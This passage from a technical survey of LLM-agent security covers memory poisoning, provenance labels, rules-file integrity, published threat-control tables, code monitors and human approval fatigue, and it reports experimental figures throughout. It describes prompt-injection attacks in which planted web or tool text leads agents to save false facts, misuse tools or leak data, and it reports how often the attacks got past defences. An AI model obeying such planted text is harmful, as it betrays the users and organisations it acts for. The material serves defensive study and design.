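Signing each entry doesn't solve the problem either, because when the agent writes a note based on a malicious page, the note still carries the agent's valid signature. Ouyang and Hou compared signatures alone with signatures plus a record of each entry's sources. They tested both against six banking attacks from AgentDojo, using a model deliberately set up to follow planted text. All six attacks succeeded against signatures alone, and none succeeded when source records were added.

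Louck used a program to check every possible sequence of events in a small model of an agent's memory, with three entries and at most two sessions. Designs that judged an entry by its wording, or by a record of sources that rewriting could erase, allowed an attack. So did a design that did not fix an entry's origin when it was saved. Software therefore has to record the origin when it saves an entry, because it cannot reliably reconstruct the origin later.

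### Permission to write to memory

A memory write can influence many later calls, so it needs a check like any other tool call with lasting effects. Bhattarai and Vu already count it among an agent's external actions, alongside sending email and changing a database. For the summarising agent, a policy might be:

```
ALLOW save_fact       if the user stated the fact
ALLOW save_fact       if it came from a tool result; mark it untrusted
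BLOCK save_procedure  if any step came from a tool result
```

The policy has to cover every way of writing to memory. Compaction may run without a tool call from the model, and some agents keep their memory in ordinary files, which a general file-writing tool or a command shell can change. The enforcement point should therefore be in front of the storage, not just in front of a tool named "save".

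As the simplest first defence, Dash and colleagues recommend narrow rules about what an agent may store. Filtering memory writes for suspicious keywords is much less useful. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) found that such a filter gave the same results as no defence with all six models tested.

### Storing the source with the entry

An entry for the false address could look like this:

```
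fact:     the manager's email address
source:   web page, document 418
trust:    untrusted
scope:    this user, email tasks
expires:  after 20 sessions
```

Trusted software fills in every field except the fact. It determines the source from the channel the text arrived through, so text on a web page does not become trusted just because it is written as if it came from the user. Any note the agent later bases on this entry inherits the label.

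The enforcement point can then apply the taint to a call weeks later. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that also stores the history of changes to each entry and, as PACT does, checks the record against the particular arguments of the call. Under Louck's rule, a consequential call may use a value if

(no untrusted entry supplied it) OR (two independent trusted sources confirm it) OR (the user approves this exact call).

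Two copies of the same web page do not count as independent sources. In tests on eight models, attacks that disguised an entry's origin succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing types of defence and never against Louck's defence. The result depends on correct labels, so a trusted tool that an attacker has taken over can still cause harm. The rule also covers only consequential actions, so a false memory can still distort an answer.

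To limit label creep, Ouyang and Hou estimate how strongly each earlier entry influenced a new one and pass on the taint only when the estimate exceeds a threshold. The estimate can miss influence as the agent rewrites its notes. In a simulation where each link was weaker than the last, a threshold of 0.30 seemed safe after one rewrite but had to be lowered to 0.10 for a chain of five. A lower threshold catches more planted content but restricts more harmless notes.

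### What enforcement adds and what it costs

Motwani's experiment separates the effect of labels from the effect of enforcing them. Each of six models played an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions and read documents containing planted facts and instructions. In one condition the software showed the labels to the model, and in another it also blocked calls that broke the rules. The table shows, for each model, the share of its 150 planted items that later caused a wrong action.

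| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Four of the models nearly always followed a visible label, so enforcement added little security for them. Their next versions may behave differently. All the attacks that still succeeded against Llama needed approval from the simulated user, who accepted one in ten bad requests.

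With enforcement and no attacker, all six models completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, down from between 89% and 100% without enforcement. The simulation contained 105 requests that depended on a known fact and 15 legitimate facts from outside documents, such as a supplier's new bank account. The figure was the same for every model because each outside fact required one question or confirmation the first time a request depended on it, which affected 15 of the 105 requests (14%). The number of requests that involve the user therefore depends on how many outside facts the agent relies on, not on how often it uses them. Motwani's attacks used fixed wording and the simulated user always knew the right answer, so a real deployment would probably do worse on both counts.

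Enforcement also reduced the number of repeated questions. When the software only showed labels, it merged entries on the same topic, and a fact the user had confirmed could become untrusted again when it was merged with an older note. In 55 of its 130 exchanges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 then asked for information the user had already given. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries apart prevented this.

### Separate memories for users and tasks

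An agent that serves several people can also spread planted content between them, or reveal one person's information to another. Bhattarai and Vu give the example of a research group whose agent learns one scientist's preferred methods and saves them in a shared file. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent reveals the scientist's unpublished plans.

Giving each user a separate memory prevents both problems if trusted software selects the memory based on the user's login and not on anything the model writes. Separating memory by task limits the damage further, because a note the agent made while reading web pages would be unavailable when it pays invoices. But the agent then cannot reuse what it learned elsewhere, so the software needs a way to share approved entries. Neither Louck nor Dash and colleagues tested shared memory, so their results don't show how much separation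 helps.

### Expiry, review and rollback

An expiry date limits how long planted content can stay in place until a suitable task comes up, but it also removes useful facts. In Motwani's tests without an attacker, three models never lacked a needed fact when there was no defence. When untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions, those models lacked a needed fact in 1% to 4% of requests. Confirmed facts did not expire.

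The source may contain its own expiry date. Chen and colleagues describe a supplier document with payment instructions that are valid only until the end of June. If the agent saves the instructions without the date, it may still follow them in July. A separate date field makes this mistake less likely than a free-text note does.

Whoever discovers planted content has to remove it without destroying the rest of the memory. Chen and colleagues asked agents to clean up their own memories. The agents removed the planted content in 86.3% of cases, but in only 56.1% of cases they both removed it and kept all the required legitimate entries. Results varied greatly even with the same memory system. With A-MEM, the success rate was 88% to 93% for OpenClaw and 21% to 49% for Hermes.

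Recording where each entry came from makes removal more reliable, because software can then delete everything that came from a particular document. When Motwani did this at the end of each run, no planted items remained. Without recorded sources, 67% to 93% of the items the agent had saved remained. Motwani did not measure how many legitimate entries the deletion removed, but it probably removed some, because the labels covered whole sessions.

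Deleting only the original entry can leave behind copies or rewritten versions that the agent has made since. In MemoryDojo, 18% to 40% of the later sessions that retrieved planted content retrieved these versions. Restoring a backup from before the attack removes them too, but it also removes everything the user has told the agent since the backup.

### Rules files that spread by copying

Coding agents read standing instructions from files such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` in the project folder. A developer who copies one of these files from another project also copies any planted instructions in it, and the agent then reads them at the start of each session.

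Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 10,008 public GitHub repositories. After an adjustment for forks, which are copies of whole projects, 10.1% of the tracked configuration files were exact duplicates of files in other repositories. About 24,400 of the roughly 30,600 files were instructions for GitHub's automated tests and releases, so 10.1% is not the rate for agents' rules files. Copying is not a fault in itself, but a correction to the original file does not reach the copies.

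Only 31 of the 6,145 agent configuration files, or 0.5%, declared limits on the agent's permissions, compared with 33% of the automation files. Madatha calls the first figure indicative, because the formats have no standard way to declare permissions and the software that searched for them was unreliable. About 58% of the agent files had not changed since they were added, although many were only a few months old.

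### Digests, lock files and checks at installation

Madatha's system, Rel(AI)Build, treats a rules file like a software package. A registry stores the approved version and its digest. When a developer installs the file, the software computes the digest again and stops the installation if it differs from the stored one. It also searches the file for passwords and keys, and rejects an agent definition that includes more tools than its permission level allows, such as a command shell for a read-only agent.

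The software then records what it installed, and from where, in a lock file. To protect the file, it adds a code computed from the file's contents and a secret key. By default, any program running under the developer's account can read that key and forge the code, and a hijacked coding agent often runs under that account. The code therefore detects accidental changes but not deliberate forgery. A signature made with a private key that the agent cannot reach would also detect forgery by the agent, but Rel(AI)Build does not yet offer one.

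In Madatha's tests, the system stopped all 10 altered files and all 15 definitions with excessive permissions. These tests show that the checks work on the cases they were built for, but they don't measure how many real attacks the checks would stop.

As with tool descriptions, a matching digest proves that the file is the same as the approved version, not that the approved version is safe. The comparison also has to run every time the agent loads the file, because a check at installation cannot detect later changes.

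Rel(AI)Build also measures how much a file's wording has changed, by dividing the number of distinct words two versions share by the number that appear in either. Adding one new word to a file with 100 distinct words gives 100/101, or about 0.99, and the software treats scores of 0.80 or higher as low risk. This score can't replace a digest, because a single added word can reverse a rule.

These checks cover only files that the developer installed through the registry. If the developer downloads a stranger's project, the agent may read that project's rules file without any check. Agent software can treat such a file as untrusted until someone reviews it, but until then the agent ignores any useful instructions about the project. Declared permissions also restrict an agent only if the program running it enforces them. Madatha reports that Claude Code rejects tools outside an agent's declared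 list, while several other coding agents do little or nothing to enforce one.

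## Published tables that pair threats with controls

Madatha's paper on coding agents has a table that lists seven threats, the main control against each, and a rating of the remaining risk. Other researchers, an industry body and several governments have published comparable tables, lists and guides. An organisation choosing controls is likely to start from one of these publications, but they differ on what counts as a threat, and few record how much risk remains after a control is applied.

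### How to fill in one row

A row starts with an asset and an attacker. In the product-recall example, the asset is the customer file, and the attacker is someone who can write on the web page but has no account on the system. The next step is to trace the attacker's path:

web page → model's context → customer file → email to a stranger

Each arrow marks a step where software could block the attack. A ban on opening the customer file would block it but would also stop the user's task, which needs the names of affected customers. A rule about who may receive the data blocks the last step and still allows the task. The final entry is the residual risk, which here is that the attacker can still put false claims about the recall into the report that reaches the manager.

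A list of threats names them and perhaps gives examples, which is only the start of matching threats to controls. A paired table adds a control for each threat, and sometimes the residual risk. An attack tree starts with the harm and works backwards through everything an attacker would have to do to cause it, so it can show several routes to the same harm, which a single table row tends to hide.

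### MATRA's attack trees

MATRA, the threat-rating method that Van hamme and colleagues applied to a booking service, has four stages. The analyst first draws a diagram of how data moves through the system and where it crosses from untrusted to trusted parts. The system's owner then rates the harm that would result if someone read, altered or disabled each asset. Next, the analyst builds a tree for each serious harm. Under the harm, the analyst lists every objective an attacker must achieve to cause it, and under each objective, the techniques and specific routes that would achieve it.

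For the booking service, this produced nine harmful outcomes. Eight were rated high, and one, poisoned long-term memory, was rated moderate. Prompt injection is a means of causing these outcomes, so it appears lower in the trees rather than among the nine, as one way to steal API keys or customer records. Most published tables give injection its own row beside the harms it can cause, so the same attack may appear twice.

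The last stage is scoring. Each route gets a likelihood of low, moderate or high, based on the attacker's skill and the controls in place. An attacker will take the easiest route to each objective but needs to achieve every objective, so

likelihood of the harm = the lowest, across objectives, of the highest likelihood among each objective's routes.

With low, moderate and high counted as 1, 2 and 3, the risk score equals likelihood times impact. This explains why a sandbox on its own did nothing for the booking service's customer records. The attacker had to make the agent follow planted instructions, which was rated 3, and then get the data out through the command shell, an email or a link:

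```
default set-up:        min(3, max(3, 3, 3)) x 3 = 9
shell closed:          min(3, max(1, 3, 3)) x 3 = 9
all three restricted:  min(3, max(1, 1, 1)) x 3 = 3
```

The rule can underestimate the risk when several moderate routes interact, so Van hamme and colleagues also look at the full set of routes.

Their trees also include accidents. In one case, the developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, but the agent writes a database command that leaves out the "unpaid" condition. The command also cancels paid bookings, and customers get refunds they did not ask for. Van hamme and colleagues score this risk 6, or 3 if the agent's database account is read-only. The lower score does not reflect that a read-only account would also prevent the cancellations the developer wanted. Their other suggestion, having a person confirm each change before it becomes permanent,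 would still let the agent do the task.

Queries heavy enough to take the booking service offline are a different threat to the same database, and the control for them is a limit on how long a query may run. A table with one row per asset could not easily show that the two threats need different controls.

### The four threats in three published tables

In Tallam's architecture, a central check evaluates an agent's plan, and four existing layers of infrastructure carry out the check's decisions. The accompanying table matches seven threats with the points in the agent's work where software can intervene. In *MCP-38*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) list 38 threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol and sort them into five categories by the kind of remedy they need. They kept a threat only if they found documented evidence that someone had carried it out, in a laboratory or a real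 system.

The table below matches their entries, and Madatha's, to the four threats. The ratings in the second column are Madatha's own.

| Threat | Madatha | Tallam | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call hijacking | Tool lists for each role (low residual risk); blocked commands and file paths (low to medium) | Checks on the whole plan and on earlier steps; narrower permissions for each tool | Narrow permissions that expire; a check on intent and arguments before each call |
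| Delegated prompt injection | Human review; warnings about changes outside the task (medium) | Checks when the agent forms a plan and before it retrieves data | Isolation of retrieved content |
| Credential exfiltration | A scanner for known patterns; storage in the operating system's keychain (low) | No row | A secret manager; short-lived tokens; limits on which components can read secrets |
| Context poisoning: sensitive data | No row | Retrieval of only what the task needs; rules against reading and then sending | Monitoring of data flows |
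| Context poisoning: planted content | Digests, a lock file and an audit log, for agent definitions (low to medium) | No row | No row for long-term memory |

All three put the decisive check in software outside the model. Madatha requires every control to be ordinary code that developers can test, and Shen and colleagues count relying too much on a model's own safeguards as a threat. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because work in this field draws on shared sources. For example, Shen and colleagues built their list partly from OWASP's catalogues of threats, and MATRA's analysts consult the same catalogues when they build a tree.

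The empty cells largely follow from what each author set out to protect. Madatha deals with the files that configure coding agents. Shen and colleagues deal with a protocol for calling tools, which does not govern an agent's memory. Tallam considers attackers who already hold a user's stolen credentials, but no row covers how the theft happens. An organisation that used any one of these tables as its checklist would miss at least one of the threats.

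Some controls appear in several rows, so the number of rows is a poor guide to how many independent barriers an attacker has to get past. Tallam lists the check on the agent's plan against four of the seven threats, including prompt injection and the evasion of required approvals. If that check fails, all four rows lose a protection. Tallam's table also assumes that no attacker has compromised the central check. Madatha likewise relies on human review for both prompt injection and malicious instructions in a downloaded project.

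Tallam's plan check stops injected instructions only when they need authority the agent lacks, a limit that its entry in the table does not show. If the user may email anyone, another rule has to catch an injected instruction to email a stranger.

### Two lists without controls

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), introduces the ten risks and gives a real incident for most of them. It does not include controls, but according to Giskard's *OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications 2026* (2025), the full document has prevention tips for each entry.

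*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, the taxonomy from September 2026, draws on 66 studies and sorts threats into 32 families. For each family, it records which part of the agent the threat affects, which boundary it crosses, which security property it violates and which kinds of agents researchers have tested it on, but the taxonomy has no column for controls.

| Threat | OWASP entry | OWASP's example | Families in the taxonomy |
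|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call hijacking | Tool Misuse | Amazon Q | Tool/inventory poisoning; privilege/agency escalation |
| Delegated prompt injection | Agent Goal Hijack | EchoLeak | Instruction/intent hijacking |
| Credential exfiltration | Identity & Privilege Abuse | None named | Credential/authority abuse; isolation/credential compromise |
| Context poisoning: sensitive data | No separate entry | – | Contextual data leakage |
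| Context poisoning: planted content | Memory & Context Poisoning | An attack on Gemini's memory | Memory/knowledge poisoning; persistent/shared-state manipulation |

OWASP's other six entries are supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, misuse of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents.

The taxonomy's boundary column helps readers choose where to block an attack path. The taxonomy compares AgentDojo's attacks with another attack that also corrupts an agent's reasoning. AgentDojo's instructions arrive in tool results, while the other attack's instructions arrive in messages between agents. A filter on tool results would therefore miss the other attack.

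The evidence behind the families is uneven. The row on instruction hijacking cites ten works, while the row on credential abuse cites one. The taxonomy covers in detail 22 studies with public code or data, of which 16 tested single agents and six tested groups of agents.

### One name for different threats

Matching controls to threats by name can go wrong because tables use similar names for different threats. In Madatha's table, "context poisoning" means altering an agent's definition file, and the control is a digest of that file. OWASP's entry with nearly the same name covers false content in document stores, memory and the context itself, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*. A digest of the definition file would not detect a false address that the agent saved from a web page.

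The meaning of "confused deputy" varies just as much. Madatha uses the term for harmful commands that an agent might run, and pairs it with a list of blocked commands. Shen and colleagues use it for the MCP approval problem described earlier, which a list of blocked commands would not address.

One threat can also appear under two names. *MCP-38* has separate entries for instructions in content that tools return ("resource content poisoning") and instructions in external data that reaches the agent through tools ("indirect prompt injection"). These look like the same threat, but they are in different categories. The first category's remedy is to validate tool descriptions, which would not protect against instructions in a malicious web page. The second category's remedy, isolating retrieved content, would help with both entries.

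Credential theft has a similar problem. For its category, *MCP-38* recommends signed tool definitions and verified identities, neither of which protects a key stored in a plain file. The detailed entry lists better controls, including a secret manager and short-lived tokens. The individual entries are therefore a better basis for choosing controls than the categories.

The same incident can lead readers to different controls, depending on how it is classified. Shen and colleagues describe attackers who put malicious files in public GitHub repositories. A developer's assistant read one through an MCP tool and then leaked data from private repositories. Shen and colleagues cite the case as evidence for three threats: indirect prompt injection, the chaining of harmless tools, and data leaks through tool output. OWASP gives what appears to be the same incident as an example of a supply-chain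 weakness. A reader who followed that classification would check where the tools came from. But in Shen and colleagues' account, the tool would have passed that check, because the harmful text was in a file it read.

### Ratings based on judgement

None of the residual ratings in these documents comes from a measured attack success rate. Madatha's ratings come closest to having tests behind them, but the tests of Rel(AI)Build described earlier used only violations that Madatha planted. None of these was a prompt injection, so the "medium" rating for prompt injection is a judgement.

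The "low" rating for credential leaks is harder to justify. The control is a scanner that searches for 13 patterns common in passwords and keys. Madatha also searched public repositories for these patterns and found matches in 318 of 10,008. Madatha calls that figure a lower bound because such a search can miss secrets in other forms. The scanner would miss the same secrets when protecting an agent. The keychain may reduce the risk further, but Madatha did not measure by how much.

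Like the scores for the credential vault, Van hamme and colleagues' scores are based on judgement, but their method shows where each judgement enters the score. A reader who disagrees with a rating can therefore change it and recalculate. They suggest replacing these judgements with results from attack benchmarks. A deployer could do this, for example, for the likelihood that planted instructions succeed, provided that the benchmark used the same model and a similar set of tools.

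Tallam describes the seven threats as foreclosed and gives no residual ratings. The argument is structural, without a formal proof. Tests of the core software confirmed that permissions shrink correctly as one agent delegates to another and that each decision takes a few millionths of a second, but Tallam has not run the full system against attacks on a live agent. Shen and colleagues' evidence shows that someone has carried out each threat, but it does not show whether the recommended controls would have stopped it.

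### The joint guidance of six agencies

On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), is more cautious than any of the tables. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

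It sorts risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. It sorts recommended practices separately, by whether someone is designing, developing, deploying or operating an agent. Readers can easily find their own duties, but it is hard to check whether any practice addresses a particular threat.

For example, the guidance describes a purchasing agent with wide access to payments, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of that access. The relevant practices are spread across the document, with limits on the agent's permissions under both design and operation, and the list of approved tools under development. In another example, an agent relies on permissions that the software checked only at start-up. The matching advice, to verify authorisation for every request, is in the part on operation.

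Of the four threats, the guidance is strongest on hijacking and credentials. It recommends temporary credentials for high-impact actions and a unique cryptographic identity for each agent. For prompt injection, it combines filters, a clear ranking of instructions, and limits on what the agent can do. It recommends monitoring how agents use memory but has no specific practice for checking what an agent writes to it.

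### Who has to provide each control

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, divides responsibility among five groups. Developers train the models and work on making them resistant to injection. Deployers provide sandboxes, narrow permissions, monitoring and logs. The other groups are the suppliers of tools and agent software, the outside services that agents deal with, and the users who decide how much access to grant. The joint guidance instead uses "developer" to mean whoever builds the agent.

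The brief does not go through the threats one by one. Applying its division to the controls in the earlier sections gives roughly this result:

| Threat | Model developer | Deployer | Tool provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call hijacking | Train the model to keep to the user's request | Limit tools and arguments for each task | Offer narrow tools with accurate descriptions |
| Delegated prompt injection | Train the model to rank the user's instructions above retrieved text | Keep retrieved text from choosing calls | Mark which parts of a result outsiders wrote |
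| Credential exfiltration | Little to contribute | Keep secrets in a broker; use short-lived tokens | Offer narrow scopes; reject tokens meant for other services |
| Context poisoning: sensitive data | Train the model to leave out unnecessary details | Restrict which recipients may get which data | Let callers request single fields |
| Context poisoning: planted content | Train the model to treat unverified notes with caution | Record the source of each memory entry; check rules files | Label results so that the agent can store their source |

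The deployer has the most work and may be unable to do some of it. For example, CaMeL's separation of planning from reading has to be built into the software that runs the agent, so a company that buys a finished agent usually cannot add it. The company can restrict the agent's credentials, put a gateway in front of the tools, or choose a product that already has the separation. The Frontier Model Forum calls the software that runs the agent a natural place for monitoring and enforcement, but its list of responsibilities only defines the suppliers of such software and gives them no particular duties.

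Deployers also depend on tool providers, because a token can only be as narrow as the scopes the service offers. A gateway can block unwanted actions, but that does not help if the token leaks.

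## How the controls perform together, with and without human approval

Most of the measurements in the earlier sections come from teams that tested their own systems on tasks they chose. A fair comparison requires the same tasks, the same attacks and the same definition of success for every control. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compares prompt-based defences, monitors outside the model, human approval and taint tracking in this way.

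### Four monitors and one test of effects

Their test environment has 13 tasks and 12 tools, including email, a database, a command shell and a tool that changes settings on industrial equipment. The attacker's text reaches the agent in a tool result. A separate program scores each run by its effects. It converts the arguments of every executed call to a standard form and checks whether the user's request authorised the call. The score does not depend on what the defence decided, so a defence cannot improve its score by raising alarms.

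The four monitors use ordinary code to check calls, and each is stricter than the one before. Aljumaily and colleagues counted how many of 33 working attack variants each would let through.

| Monitor | Variants admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 27 | 82% |
| Basic argument checks | 18 | 55% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 18% |
| Permissions for the current task, with a rule against sending out confidential data | 1 | 3% |

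The basic and hardened checks implement the same idea, but the hardened code handles the different ways of writing the same argument more thoroughly, which cut the number of admitted variants by two-thirds. A buyer who reads only that a product "validates arguments" cannot tell which kind of check it uses.

### What happened with real models

The stronger of the study's two kinds of evidence comes from runs with real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are small open-weight models from Alibaba. The study tested each defence in 156 attack runs and 78 ordinary runs per model.

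| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B | Tasks completed, 1.5B | Attacks that succeeded, 7B | Tasks completed, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 50% | 86% | 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 59% | 55% | 100% |
| Marked text and a detector | 10% | 37% | 0% | 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 78% | 67% | 99% |
| Basic argument checks | 10% | 73% | 21% | 100% |
| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 68% | 22% | 95% |
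| Task permissions | 1% | 71% | 8% | 99% |
| Task permissions, marked text and a detector | 0% | 44% | 0% | 100% |

With task permissions, the strongest monitor, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of attack runs, but the monitor let through only 1.3% and 7.7% of the attacks. All 14 successful attacks came from one task, in which planted text led the agent to write false information in a report it was allowed to write. The larger model failed all 12 of its attack runs on that task. Its 7.7% therefore comes from one task in 13, and a set with more report-writing tasks would produce a higher figure.

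The basic and hardened checks performed about equally here because the arguments were written the same way in every attack. The defences that act on the model were less predictable. A warning in the prompt made almost no difference to the smaller model but stopped about a third of the attacks on the larger one.

The monitor also helped the smaller model complete more tasks by blocking its unauthorised calls. Without a defence, that model made such calls by mistake in 40% of ordinary runs.

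The strongest monitor has an advantage in this design because its permissions are identical to the list that the judging program uses to determine what the user authorised. The result therefore shows how well a monitor works when its policy is exactly right. The earlier tests of task permissions, however, found many errors in policies written by language models.

### What the simulation assumes

Aljumaily and colleagues studied persistent attackers, human reviewers and failures of taint tracking only in simulation, with a formula in place of the model. They assumed that the chance of obeying planted text rises steadily with the strength of the attack, and that defences in the prompt weaken as the attacker keeps trying. They scored harm from 0 to 10 according to the tool, with 3 for writing a file, 5 for sending an email and 10 for sending out confidential data.

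The table shows their worst case, in which a model always obeys the attacker and tries every variant. An action is severe if it scores at least 8.

| Defence | Runs with an unauthorised effect | Runs with a severe action | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked text and a detector | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| List of permitted tools | 92% | 62% | 7.08 |
| Hardened argument checks | 62% | 8% | 2.92 |
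| Task permissions | 23% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Task permissions, with approval of severe actions | 23% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Task permissions, with approval of severe actions and of tainted ones | 9% | 0% | 0.26 |
| Approval and taint tracking, no monitor | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |

The runs with real models contradicted the assumption that prompt-based defences eventually fail under repeated attempts. In the simulation, an adaptive attacker with 25 attempts always got past the marked text and detector. The success rates measured with the real models imply that ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time against the smaller model and never against the larger one. A separate test of the smaller model also contradicted the assumption about attack strength. The model followed one medium-strength attack half the time, but the three supposedly strongest attacks less than 5% of the time.

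Those real attacks had fixed wording, so they don't show that the detector would withstand an attacker who studied it. Adaptive attackers have defeated most of the input-level defences researchers have tested against them.

The worst-case result for task permissions depends on neither assumption, because the simulated model always obeys, but it does depend on the policy being complete. When each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, average harm rose from 0.69 to 1.62, and at 40% it rose to 3.21. Human review of tainted actions reduced average harm to 0.80 and 2.17, respectively.

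### Where a reviewer helps in the simulation

Asking a person to approve severe actions added no protection beyond task permissions, because the monitor had already blocked every severe action an attacker wanted. The improvement from 0.69 to 0.26 came from also asking for approval of lesser actions, such as writing a report, once the agent had read untrusted text. The remaining attacks put false or harmful content into permitted calls. Ordinary code cannot judge that content, but a person might notice it.

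This meant 0.57 approval requests per harmless task. Dropping nearly all the requests triggered by severity alone, while keeping those triggered by taint, cut the number by a third without increasing harm. If taint tracking failed completely, harm returned to 0.69, the level with the monitor alone.

The simulated reviewer catches a harmful request with probability

0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ,

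where L is the average number of approval requests per harmless task and k is the number of earlier requests and attempts in the attack. The middle term represents fatigue from routine work, and the last represents an attacker who keeps asking. With 0.6 requests per harmless task, the reviewer catches 74% of harmful first requests. After ten earlier requests, the figure is 36%.

This explains why approval failed completely without a monitor. Even a reviewer who never tires and has a 90% chance of catching each harmful request has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of approving at least one of 20. When the simulation removed both fatigue and the effect of repetition, severe actions still got through in 92.6% of runs.

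An approval budget allows a fixed number of approval requests per task, after which the software automatically refuses the rest. Without a monitor, a budget of one request reduced severe actions from 100% of runs to 17.3%, and a budget of two to 37.4%. With task permissions and taint-triggered review, a budget of one lowered average harm from 0.24 to 0.04 and the task completion rate by about half a percentage point. An attacker could use up the budget on purpose, which would stop the user's task but not cause the harmful action.

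### How people handle real approval prompts

Actual reviewers seem to do much worse than the simulated one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task while the software replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

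The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But the decline over a session is what we would expect from approval fatigue. If real reviewers start at 17% instead of 90%, human review would reduce harm much less than it does in the simulation.

Many users also turn the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sandbox as the safe way to avoid prompts, but somebody has to configure it for each new capability. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a prompt to run a set-up script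 shows the script's name but not its effects.

Such behaviour also makes past approvals a poor guide to what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working. Software that learns permissions from those approvals could create standing rules from decisions that users made without paying attention.

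### Better prompts and rules set in advance

Some harmful requests look harmless even to an attentive reviewer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text leads the agent to build the report from raw invoice rows instead. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor, and nothing in that request shows that the report was built from raw rows.

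Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. One kind contained the same facts as the full log and also combined the relevant steps into one statement of what the action would do.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
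| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| User's restriction and a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped, but the advantage of the summary over the log could be due to chance. After adjustment, the summary did better by 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Even the short description did better than the prompts in Anthropic's experiment, probably because the volunteers knew that their job was to judge requests and, on average, half the requests they saw were harmful.

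The summary depends on software that tracks which data the agent used to build each file. In a separate test, that software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a reviewer would have received no useful warning of the rest.

Users can also set rules in advance to reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third wrote rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

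The rules reduced the number of approval prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group that wrote them blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour than the group that approved each action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what they were asked about. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that ran in this group. The agent in this study overreached without an attacker, but an injected request would reach the user through the same approval prompt.

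Users may pay more attention when they make fewer, larger decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes designs that ask the user to approve a whole plan at once. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. They may reject plans mainly because they want different work done, so the higher rate does not prove they would notice an attack.

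### Replacing the reviewer with a model

In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, a classifier reviews each tool call and blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

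The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. It missed 116, and the testers had rejected only six of those, so adding a human reviewer would have helped very little. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. People who choose manual approval may do different work, so the difference is not necessarily due to the classifier.

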